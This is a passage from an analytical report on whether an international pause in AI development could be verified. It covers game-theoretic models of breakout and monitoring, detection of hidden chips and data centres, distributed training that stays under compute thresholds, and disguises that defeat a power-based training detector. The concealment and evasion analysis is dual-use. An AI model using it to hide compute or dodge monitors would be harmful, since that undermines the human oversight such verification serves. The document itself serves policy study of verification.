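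Inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, so their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country starts racing again. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out without an answer, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. Breaking out does not pay if

1 − e^(−mw) ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

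The numerator is how much an undiscovered breakout adds to a country's payoff, and the denominator is how much a country that has broken out loses by being discovered.

The 32 percent chance of discovery in Gan's model is far below the 90 percent that deterrence requires in Debs and Monteiro's example. A target caught arming in that example loses only the cost of the weapon, while countries caught by inspectors in Gan's model lose the large gains they get from the agreement.

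As the window shortens, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32 percent chance. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the average number of discoveries per month. Before monitoring is counted, each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under the agreement than in a race, so neither will accept an m above 0.056, or one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate, the window has to last at least 6.89 months.

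| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to discovery needed (months) | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 | no |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation would last at least to month 31.8. By then the remaining pause would be no longer than the follower's catch-up time, so the planned restart would come before a breakout could succeed and the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries could not agree even at the start.

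Even when monitoring is just strict enough to deter, a follower that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent on the first day, inspectors would have to make discoveries six times as fast. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The pause therefore works only for governments that trust their rival to weigh gains and losses roughly as the model assumes. A government that feared a reckless rival would want much more monitoring than it could justify.

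Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries accept the monitoring, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

### What the dates depend on

Gan presents month 18.9 as an illustration, not a forecast. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and had no evidence for how much countries value survival and control. The shorter catch-up times later in the pause follow from these inputs and the assumed growth of compute.

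Modest changes to the assumptions greatly change how long cooperation lasts. Cooperation would end at month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart or compute doubled every three months. If the leader could expect 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and cooperation would last only until month 2.9. If both countries did the same safety research and could verify it, cooperation would last until month 25.5. The main example fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months. If that window also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

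Countries that are more alike have less time to react. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could never agree to a pause at the assumed monitoring cost, but they could at least begin one at half that cost.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. If compute grows while both countries' AI stands still, a later breakout takes less time to succeed. But this assumes that the agreement lets compute keep growing. If both countries also stopped adding chips, they could keep the window from shrinking, as long as each could check that the other had no hidden ones.

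Being overtaken may matter less than the payoffs imply. In Gan's simulation, a follower that broke out on the first day would pass the paused leader but then slow down, because it would have nobody ahead to learn from. The leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only arriving first mattered, the leader could therefore ignore the breakout. It would do lasting harm only if the follower could use its temporary lead for something important.

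### Firms that cannot tell whether a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that may fail to see a rival's restraint rather than its investment. Two firms develop a dangerous technology, and each earns more the further it is ahead. As long as either continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Each firm can stop at any time but cannot start again.

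If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress, the firms do not race forever. Beyond some level of technology, each prefers to stop if the other does. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

When news of a stop arrives late, a firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing. In the paper's numerical example, each firm gets 10 if both stop together, 1.18 if they race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out. A race that continued would end in disaster after one unit of time on average, though the unit doesn't correspond to any number of months or years.

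If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind without ending the race. In the example, this is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, which is 15 times the expected wait for disaster. The threshold is this high because stopping together is worth so much more to the firms than racing.

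With faster news, the rivals eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and finish slightly ahead, so both continue for a while past the point where they should have stopped. When news travels fast, this extra time is at most roughly proportional to how long the news takes to arrive.

### When faster detection makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm knows its rival is rational, and suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Two rational firms can still try to coordinate, either by both stopping on an agreed date without waiting for proof, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows.

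Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because a rival that is also willing to stop will find out and follow sooner. But it undermines an agreement to stop on a set date, because a firm risks less by racing past the date and stopping only once it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

The next table applies the paper's formulas and example values to firms that think there is only about an 8 percent chance that their rival is willing to stop. The first two payoffs assume that a willing rival keeps to the agreed date, and the third assumes that it also stops once it learns that the other firm has.

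| Average delay before news of a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Firms can keep to the date, but may also race forever |
| 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.18 | Firms race until disaster |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

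When the average delay falls from 3.3 to 1.25, a firm does better to keep racing and check than to stop on the agreed date. Neither firm stops as agreed, and stopping first is still not worth the risk. Better information has thus removed their only way to avoid disaster. When the delay falls to 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection below the threshold increases arming but still makes war less likely. Here, it can make the final outcome worse. With these values, however, this happens only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop between about 7 and 12 percent. Firms that trust each other more can already rely on stopping first by the time faster news undermines the agreed date. The result also depends on a stop being permanent. If a rival could restart in secret, firms would gain less by waiting for confirmation that it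 had stopped.

### Models that stay inside the company

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and speed up their AI development. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Pacing means both firms develop AI at speed g, so neither firm's AI ever gets ahead of safety research.

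Each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, a fixed time L after developing them. A firm that breaks the pace can race unseen for a time L and build a lead of L(1 − g). When the rival notices, it races too, but both firms then move at top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead.

Whether firms can keep to the pace depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. Let a firm's profit grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Suppose the danger per unit of time is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If that danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms prefer to race, so pacing is impossible even if they can see each other's progress. If it is at least (1 − g)α, a firm will keep to the pace however long it could hide a departure, because racing would put too much of its own future profit at risk.

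Visibility matters only when the danger is between these two levels. With values from one of the paper's examples (g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3), the levels are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is 0.6, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most 0.09 units of time. The limit rises to 0.35 if the danger is 0.8 and to 0.61 if it is 0.9. These units do not translate into months.

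Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could work inside a company and track its research. This would shorten the lag between making progress and revealing it, without forcing the company to release its models early. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to pace their work so that safety research could catch up.

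The model assumes that an undeployed system earns nothing and poses no danger, and that both firms have the same fixed top speed. A firm that used an internal system to speed up its own research might exceed that speed and build a larger lead than L(1 − g). The model may therefore understate what a firm could gain in secret, by an amount that depends on how much better internal systems are than public ones.

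### Knowing how strong the rival is

Rivals may also be unsure of each other's capabilities, even if neither is cheating. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where states decide how much to invest in safety. Gan describes their central question as how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk.

A simple example shows how information about capability could either raise or lower risk. Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 1, and are equally likely to be closely matched or far apart. If they are closely matched, a developer that neglects safety raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, whatever the other does. If they are far apart, neglecting safety does not affect its chance of winning. When neither knows which case applies, neglecting safety is worth 0.15 on average.

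If neglecting safety also exposes a developer to 0.2 of extra danger, neither developer will neglect it while both are uncertain. Once they can see each other's capability, closely matched developers will neglect safety, because they gain 0.3 by doing so. Information therefore turns half of all races from safe to dangerous. But if the extra danger is only 0.1, both developers neglect safety while uncertain. Information then makes half the races safer, because developers that know they are far apart have no reason to take the risk.

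Governments may therefore sometimes prefer not to know how close a race is. Learning that a rival is far behind may calm the leading side, but if the two learn that they are level, both may take more risks. Governments could still check whether a developer is keeping to a pause, since a monitoring system could in principle report this without revealing how good the developer's best model is.

### When the punishment is another race

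Of these models, only Patell and Guest's includes a preventive attack. The countries in Gan's model and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to a rival only by continuing or resuming their own development. This response is less violent than an attack, but in some circumstances it is also a weaker threat.

In Debs and Monteiro's basic model, the deterrer can destroy a programme by attacking it, so it loses nothing by detecting the programme late, as long as it does so before the weapon is ready. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the punishment is racing, which leaves the cheater's programme intact. The cheater keeps the lead it built before discovery, so each extra month of secrecy makes the punishment less effective.

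Racing is also dangerous for the country that threatens to race. Gan's payoffs make the threat to restart believable, because a leader that restarts gets 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by waiting. But those payoffs are based on only a 40 percent chance of catastrophe when both race. In Gan's simulation of the same scenario, a race from the start of the pause leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. At the assumed monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

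The threat of missile strikes in MAIM had a similar weakness, since carrying it out could hurt the attacker more than it helped. A threat of sabotage might be more believable than a threat to start a dangerous race, if the sabotage did limited damage. If sabotage left a cheater with 0.2 instead of 1.0 and nothing else in Gan's example changed, the necessary chance of discovery would fall from 32 to 23 percent, and cooperation could last until about month 29. But governments would then have a reason to prepare sabotage, and an innocent country would again risk an attack.

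In Gan's model, nobody acts on suspicion alone and inspectors never report a breakout that did not happen, so it has no equivalent of the invasion of Iraq. If false reports were possible, one could start a race by mistake. A country that restarted because of a false report would be breaking the pause, which would give its rival good reason to restart too, and each would get 1.0 instead of 2.5. If an honest country ran a 10 percent risk of this, its expected payoff from keeping the agreement would fall to 2.35, and deterring a real breakout would require a 39 percent chance of discovering it, up from 32 percent.

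A mistaken race might be easier to reverse than a mistaken war. Two governments that discovered the error could stop again without anyone having died or any data centre having been destroyed, provided that neither had yet caused a catastrophe or gained a lead it refused to give up. They would also need a way to show that the report was false. If the report concerned a hidden data centre, the accused country would have to prove that none existed.

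## How much computing power and training can be hidden

Nobody can rule out a hidden data centre, but a large one is much harder to hide than a small one. A covert AI project needs chips, which only a few companies make, and it has to run them for weeks or months, which takes a lot of electricity. Researchers have studied how well outsiders could detect the chips, the building and the computation. Most of them assume an international agreement with inspections, and none gives an overall figure for the detection probability p.

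These studies measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. With its share of cooling and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, so a site with 10,000 of them draws at least 10 megawatts (MW).

### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and attributed the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could also trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for.

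This puts a rough ceiling of about a million chips on the largest hidden cluster, even if one owner had every missing chip. The real maximum is probably far lower, because the missing chips are likely to have many owners, and a million H100s in one place would need at least 1,000 MW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. But the figure of a million is based on judgement rather than a count, and the ceiling would double if two million were missing. Computing power also depends on the type of chip, since an older Nvidia A100 has about a third of the capacity of an H100.

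Epoch has identified sites that hold about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large sites. About 12 million others have a known owner but no confirmed location in Epoch's data. A government could take over some of these 12 million for a secret project without changing the count. The ceiling therefore limits what an unknown owner could do, but not what a state could do with the help of a well-known company. American analysts looking for a Chinese project would also have to consider the 1.12 million chips attributed only to China. A covert project with 100,000 of them would use 9 percent.

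Smuggling makes ownership records less reliable. Weak enforcement and limited penalties have not stopped sophisticated networks from smuggling restricted American chips into China, and Chinese firms have used shell companies to get past chip factories' customer checks. A smuggled chip may still be recorded under its first buyer, which would place it among the 15.7 million traced chips rather than the missing million. Koopmanschap and Barten's accounting has no separate figure for smuggled chips. If smugglers had moved 1 percent of the traced chips, they would have moved 157,000, enough for a very large cluster. Even accurate ownership records would not show who is using a chip, because Chinese companies can rent American chips through cloud services.

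New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors at these companies could track each new chip until someone installs it at a monitored site. A cheat would then have to rely mainly on chips hidden before the agreement began.

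### Finding the building

How easily outsiders can find a data centre depends mainly on its cooling equipment and electricity use. The figures in the table are from Koopmanschap and Barten, except the higher power figure in the last row, which is from the underwater study described below.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Data centres at least this large |
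|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Up to 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | The same kind of equipment on a much larger scale | Fewer |

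Satellites are most useful for detecting sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A site with 10,000 fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on a much bigger building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not have this mismatch between cooling equipment and building size.

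The main test of satellite detection used a computer program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four small sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on this one analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

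False alarms are a further problem. If a program wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings for a single hidden data centre will flag about 1,000 innocent ones. A government would then need other evidence to choose among the flagged buildings. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, such unreliable evidence leads to attacks on innocent targets.

Electricity records could help find a hidden data centre, because data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most businesses do not. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines have equally steady demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A data centre that uses only 0.1 MW is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers.

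Procurement records, building permits and informants can reveal a site whatever the building looks like. They also work better for large sites, which need more workers, suppliers and paperwork. Using several sources can raise the chance of detection. If satellites had a 60 percent chance of finding a site and informants independently had a 50 percent chance, at least one would find it 80 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a state that hides a site from satellites will probably also limit how many people know about it.

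Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were hiding them. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The paper attaches no probabilities to these judgements.

### A data centre on the sea floor

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine an extreme case in which a state trains a model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They use rough calculations and published figures, many from companies that sell underwater data centres. They estimate that the site would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed containers spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of sea floor. Microsoft's best-known trial used a single container that drew 0.24 MW.

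Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians on land can often fix a fault by reseating or cleaning a connector, but this is hard to do in a sealed container under the sea, so the operator would need to install many spare parts and connections in advance.

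Once the site was running, a rival would probably not notice its heat, because in most open coastal water it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the hum of its electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but their estimate of the noise at the source could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction. A microphone that close would usually have to be in the other country's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum.

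Construction would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the large power cables such a site would need. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the shipyards that could build the containers. Repair ships might also reveal the site later. But if the cable was in place before monitoring began, a rival might have missed its best chance to detect the site.

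Teague and colleagues judge that a data centre would be easier to hide underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than in the sea. Their reassuring results about underwater sites therefore don't extend to hidden sites in general.

### Training across many small sites

Large training runs normally take place at one site because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data. Distributed training reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes over the internet and continue from the result. Each site can be too small to recognise in satellite images or to fall under an agreement's reporting rules.

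Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate how much training a developer could do this way. Rahman assumes sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents, fairly ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training. Several laws and proposals regulate models above a threshold of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The table gives these thresholds in trillion trillions of operations, and its last column shows how much compute a developer would need at a single efficient site to make an equally good model.

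| Threshold | Where it applies | Hardware cost of reaching it with small sites | Compute for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proposed international ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 |
| 10 | The European Union's AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 |
| 100 | California's law SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 21 |

Reaching the first two thresholds is cheap for a government or a large company. Reaching the third costs over 120 times as much as reaching the second, but the resulting model is only as good as one trained with about three times the compute of the second. One reason is that the copies of the model trained at different sites diverge, so combining them wastes some of the work. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer must train a small model for much longer than is efficient.

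Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as the best current ones. The simulator's results make this doubtful. Even the $3.8 billion run would be equivalent to 21 trillion trillion operations at one site, which is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Better training methods would now get more out of the same compute, but the best current models benefit from those methods too. Rahman considers the simulator's quality adjustment too harsh when a developer trains a model somewhat longer than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. But the $3.8 billion run goes far beyond that, training its model on about 50 times the efficient amount of data.

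The simulator also extrapolates well beyond what anyone has tried. The largest published run of this type used about half a trillion trillion operations, which is 1/200 of California's threshold, and the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model. The estimates for the lower thresholds are therefore more reliable than those for the highest.

An agreement that slows AI development also makes long secret runs more worthwhile. A run that takes too long will lose to a later one with better chips, better methods and more money. If gH, gS and gI are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, the longest run worth starting lasts

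T = 1/(gH + gS + gI).

At current growth rates, Rahman puts this at about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement, where all three grow much more slowly, it would be about two years. Distributed training therefore threatens a pause more than it threatens the balance between rivals who are still racing.

Rahman suggests that chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such projects detectable again. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not help, because there is little of it and it is encrypted. The simulator does not estimate how often these measures would succeed.

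A registry would have to be almost complete. The $31 million run needs fewer than 600 chips and even the largest run needs only about 75,000, while Koopmanschap and Barten cannot account for a million. Informants are more promising against the largest run because it needs about 4,700 sites. If each site independently has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one does so is 99 percent for the largest run but only 3 percent for the $31 million run, which needs 34 sites.

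### Recognising training from its power use

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a new model or serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using an electricity meter to tell the difference. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. They draw less power during the pause, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Customers' requests arrive at different times and produce no steady rhythm.

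The rhythm of a real run speeds up and slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The detector divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces and looks for a frequency that stands out in every piece and changes only gradually from one to the next. Engineers developed this technique for sonar, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves.

On simulated data, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes when the operator did not try to hide them. It raised a false alarm in 1 percent of periods without a major training run. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising a run. Only one kind of disguise hid the run in most five-minute periods, and its most effective version hid it in 73 percent of them.

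Longer observation makes even this disguise much less effective. Over a day's 288 five-minute periods, the detector would raise about three alarms by chance at an innocent site and an average of about 78 at a site with a disguised run. By combining the evidence across periods, it caught 44 percent of the disguised runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day, while falsely flagging only 3 of 2,000 innocent sites. Almost all the runs it missed on the first day would have escaped however long it watched.

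The disguise also makes training less efficient. When Kimpson and colleagues tested it on a very small language model, they needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model, or 81 percent more after adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise. They did not test whether the increase would be similar for a large model.

In the numerical example of Debs and Monteiro's model, arming costs 0.05 and is worth 0.5, so deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.9. The detector's 87 percent is just short of this, since a target could expect to gain 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065 from a secret run, more than the cost of arming. But if compute makes up the whole cost of arming, the disguise raises that cost to about 0.097, and a secret run is no longer worthwhile. An undisguised run would cost less, but the detector would almost certainly catch it. Detection and the extra cost can therefore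 together deter a target that neither would deter alone. They would still fail if the advantage were worth 1, because the expected gain would then be 0.13, which exceeds even the higher cost.

This calculation applies only if inspectors know about the site, the operator cannot tamper with the meter, and no equipment smooths the site's power use before the meter measures it. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the detector at a real data centre. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, might produce a similar rhythm, and the false-alarm rate could be higher than in the simulations. If an agreement allowed small training runs, inspectors could not use the detector to tell them from banned larger ones, because it does not measure the size of a run.

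### How large a covert project might be

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. According to the essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would find the largest data centres by their size and power use, and trace most other chips through the manufacturers' customer records. Inspectors would then monitor the chips at approved sites. The essay's author wrote parts of Plan A, so the essay is not an independent check on the estimate.

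Plan A is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, who count a million chips, or 5 percent of today's total, as missing. Much of the difference may arise because Epoch relied on public information, while Plan A assumes that both governments open their companies' records.

In a more detailed estimate, the AI Futures Project assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. If both the Chinese effort and American enforcement are competent, it gives an 80 percent chance that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The missing 1.5 percent in *Introducing Plan A* is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

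In one version of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The group's central estimate is 1.5 million, but that does not account for the chance that someone detects the project. About half the world's compute would be available for AI research, so the smaller project would have 1/200 as much as everyone else combined, and the group expects this gap to slow it greatly. *Introducing Plan A* reports that a covert project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

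The share is small partly because the scenario assumes enormous growth in the total. In absolute terms, 500,000 H100-equivalents is five times the size of the largest site in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, and would need at least 500 MW of power. The project would have to hide either a few very conspicuous sites or hundreds of small ones, which would require more people to keep the secret.

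It also matters whose chips are missing. *Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5 percent figure first to all existing chips and later to China's alone. Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5 percent is about 300,000. If all the missing chips were China's, they would be more than a quarter of the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China. Locating under three quarters of China's chips might reassure American officials much less than locating 98.5 percent of the world's.

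Members of the AI Futures Project say their intuitions about covert projects differed and they remain quite uncertain. They think outsiders would very probably eventually discover a project with computing power equivalent to 500,000 H100 chips. Their confidence that none would remain by 2040 depends partly on future technology such as reliable lie detectors. They also think covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had already greatly accelerated AI research. New methods could leak to a covert project even if chips did not, and some progress may need little extra compute.

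The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would let governments see each other's AI work without giving them a procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the discussion below the essay, its author, like Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts AI with a nuclear attack, because experts might look at the same training run and disagree about whether it was dangerous. So better monitoring might not give the deterrer clear enough evidence to justify an attack.

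The essay also argues that the monitoring would give governments access to most of what people and companies do with AI. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that other plans would create greater surveillance risks, and that Plan A could still work with stronger privacy protection. According to the essay, China would be unlikely to accept such an intrusive arrangement when it might catch up with the United States anyway. If either government refused, most of the 98.5 percent estimate would no longer apply.

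### What rivals can see without an agreement

Most of the methods described here need the cooperation of the country being observed. Inspectors need permission to enter a site or install a meter. Electricity companies have to share their records, and aircraft have to be allowed into the country's airspace. A chip registry needs honest reports from owners and manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

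Satellites do not need permission, so p, the chance of detection, can still be high for a large, ordinary-looking data centre. But if a company trained a secret model at a site that also served customers, a rival could learn almost nothing about the training from even perfect images of the building. None of these studies estimates how likely spies or hackers would be to detect it. If they had a 50 percent chance of success, the target in the earlier example could expect to gain 0.25 from a bid costing 0.05.

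A target can also choose where to hide its work. Good meters at declared sites will not deter it if it can cheaply use an undeclared one, and good satellite coverage will not help much if the target can train the model inside a known commercial site. Deterrence therefore depends on the value of p for the hiding method that benefits the target most, not on the average over all methods.

The United States and China would not have equally good information. Most of the companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips are in the United States or places friendly to it, so Washington could ask for their sales records without China's consent. Those records would be less useful for tracking smuggled chips or chips China makes itself. China has less influence over the chip companies, but it can use American building permits, company documents and press reports, which were among the sources Epoch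 used to identify large sites.

Human sources could fill some of these gaps, since an employee may know what a training run is for even when no outside measurement can show it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make them more important. It predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but will also flood governments with disinformation and noise, and may make electronic communications less secure. AI may also make spying more dangerous, because counterintelligence services could use it to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate.

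## How much AI-driven AI research can be hidden

A government could know where all its rival's chips are and still not know how good the rival's AI is. Developers now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next system. If this made progress much faster, the speedup could happen inside a data centre that the government had watched for years, with no new building and no extra electricity. A better training method consists of knowledge and code, so satellites cannot photograph it.

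A rival that correctly measures a developer's chips, staff and money may still misjudge what the developer's newest internal model can do. Suppose AI assistance doubles the developer's rate of progress and nobody outside notices. After a year, a rival that relied on chip counts and past experience would underestimate the developer by a year's progress at the old rate. In Iran, inspectors could at least measure the uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test the internal model, which outsiders can do only if the developer lets them or if they steal it.

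### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Showing this takes evidence from inside the companies. In 2026, outsiders got most of this evidence from what the companies chose to publish.

| What happened | When | When outsiders learned of it | Who measured it | Could the public check it? |
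|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents worked more hours than people at Anthropic | March | Together with figures for August | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude was worth more than its monthly staff costs | April | November | Anthropic | No |
| Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development | August | September | Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI had an "automated research intern" | By September | September | OpenAI | No |
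| An unreleased OpenAI model had written 722 mathematics manuscripts | By October | October | OpenAI | Many of the proofs, but not the model |
| Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before | October | November | METR, an outside evaluator | Mostly not |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains how Anthropic arrived at 26 percent. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work Claude led rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and no area of the work had reached full autonomy. The evidence came from Slack messages and other internal records, which Anthropic noted it had used its own models to rate. Even accurate ratings would not show how much faster research was going, because that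 depends on whether the tasks Claude led were the ones holding up the rest.

OpenAI's claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also relies on the company's own measurements. OpenAI defines an automated research intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

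The mathematics is easier to check. Many of the manuscripts OpenAI published in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Mathematicians could therefore confirm that the unreleased model was good enough to produce those proofs, but they could not tell how long OpenAI had had it or how good it was at AI research.

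Anthropic disclosed the value of its internal Claude use in a filing for its planned stock market listing. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. A rival watching the data centres from outside could hardly have seen this growth, because the same chips can serve customers or Anthropic's own researchers. The value of internal use passed monthly staff costs about seven months before the public learned that it had.

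### The gap between internal and public models

The best evidence on hidden output comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

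That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. A team with months of access and the company's cooperation therefore could not tell whether the speed-up was slight or close to threefold, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less.

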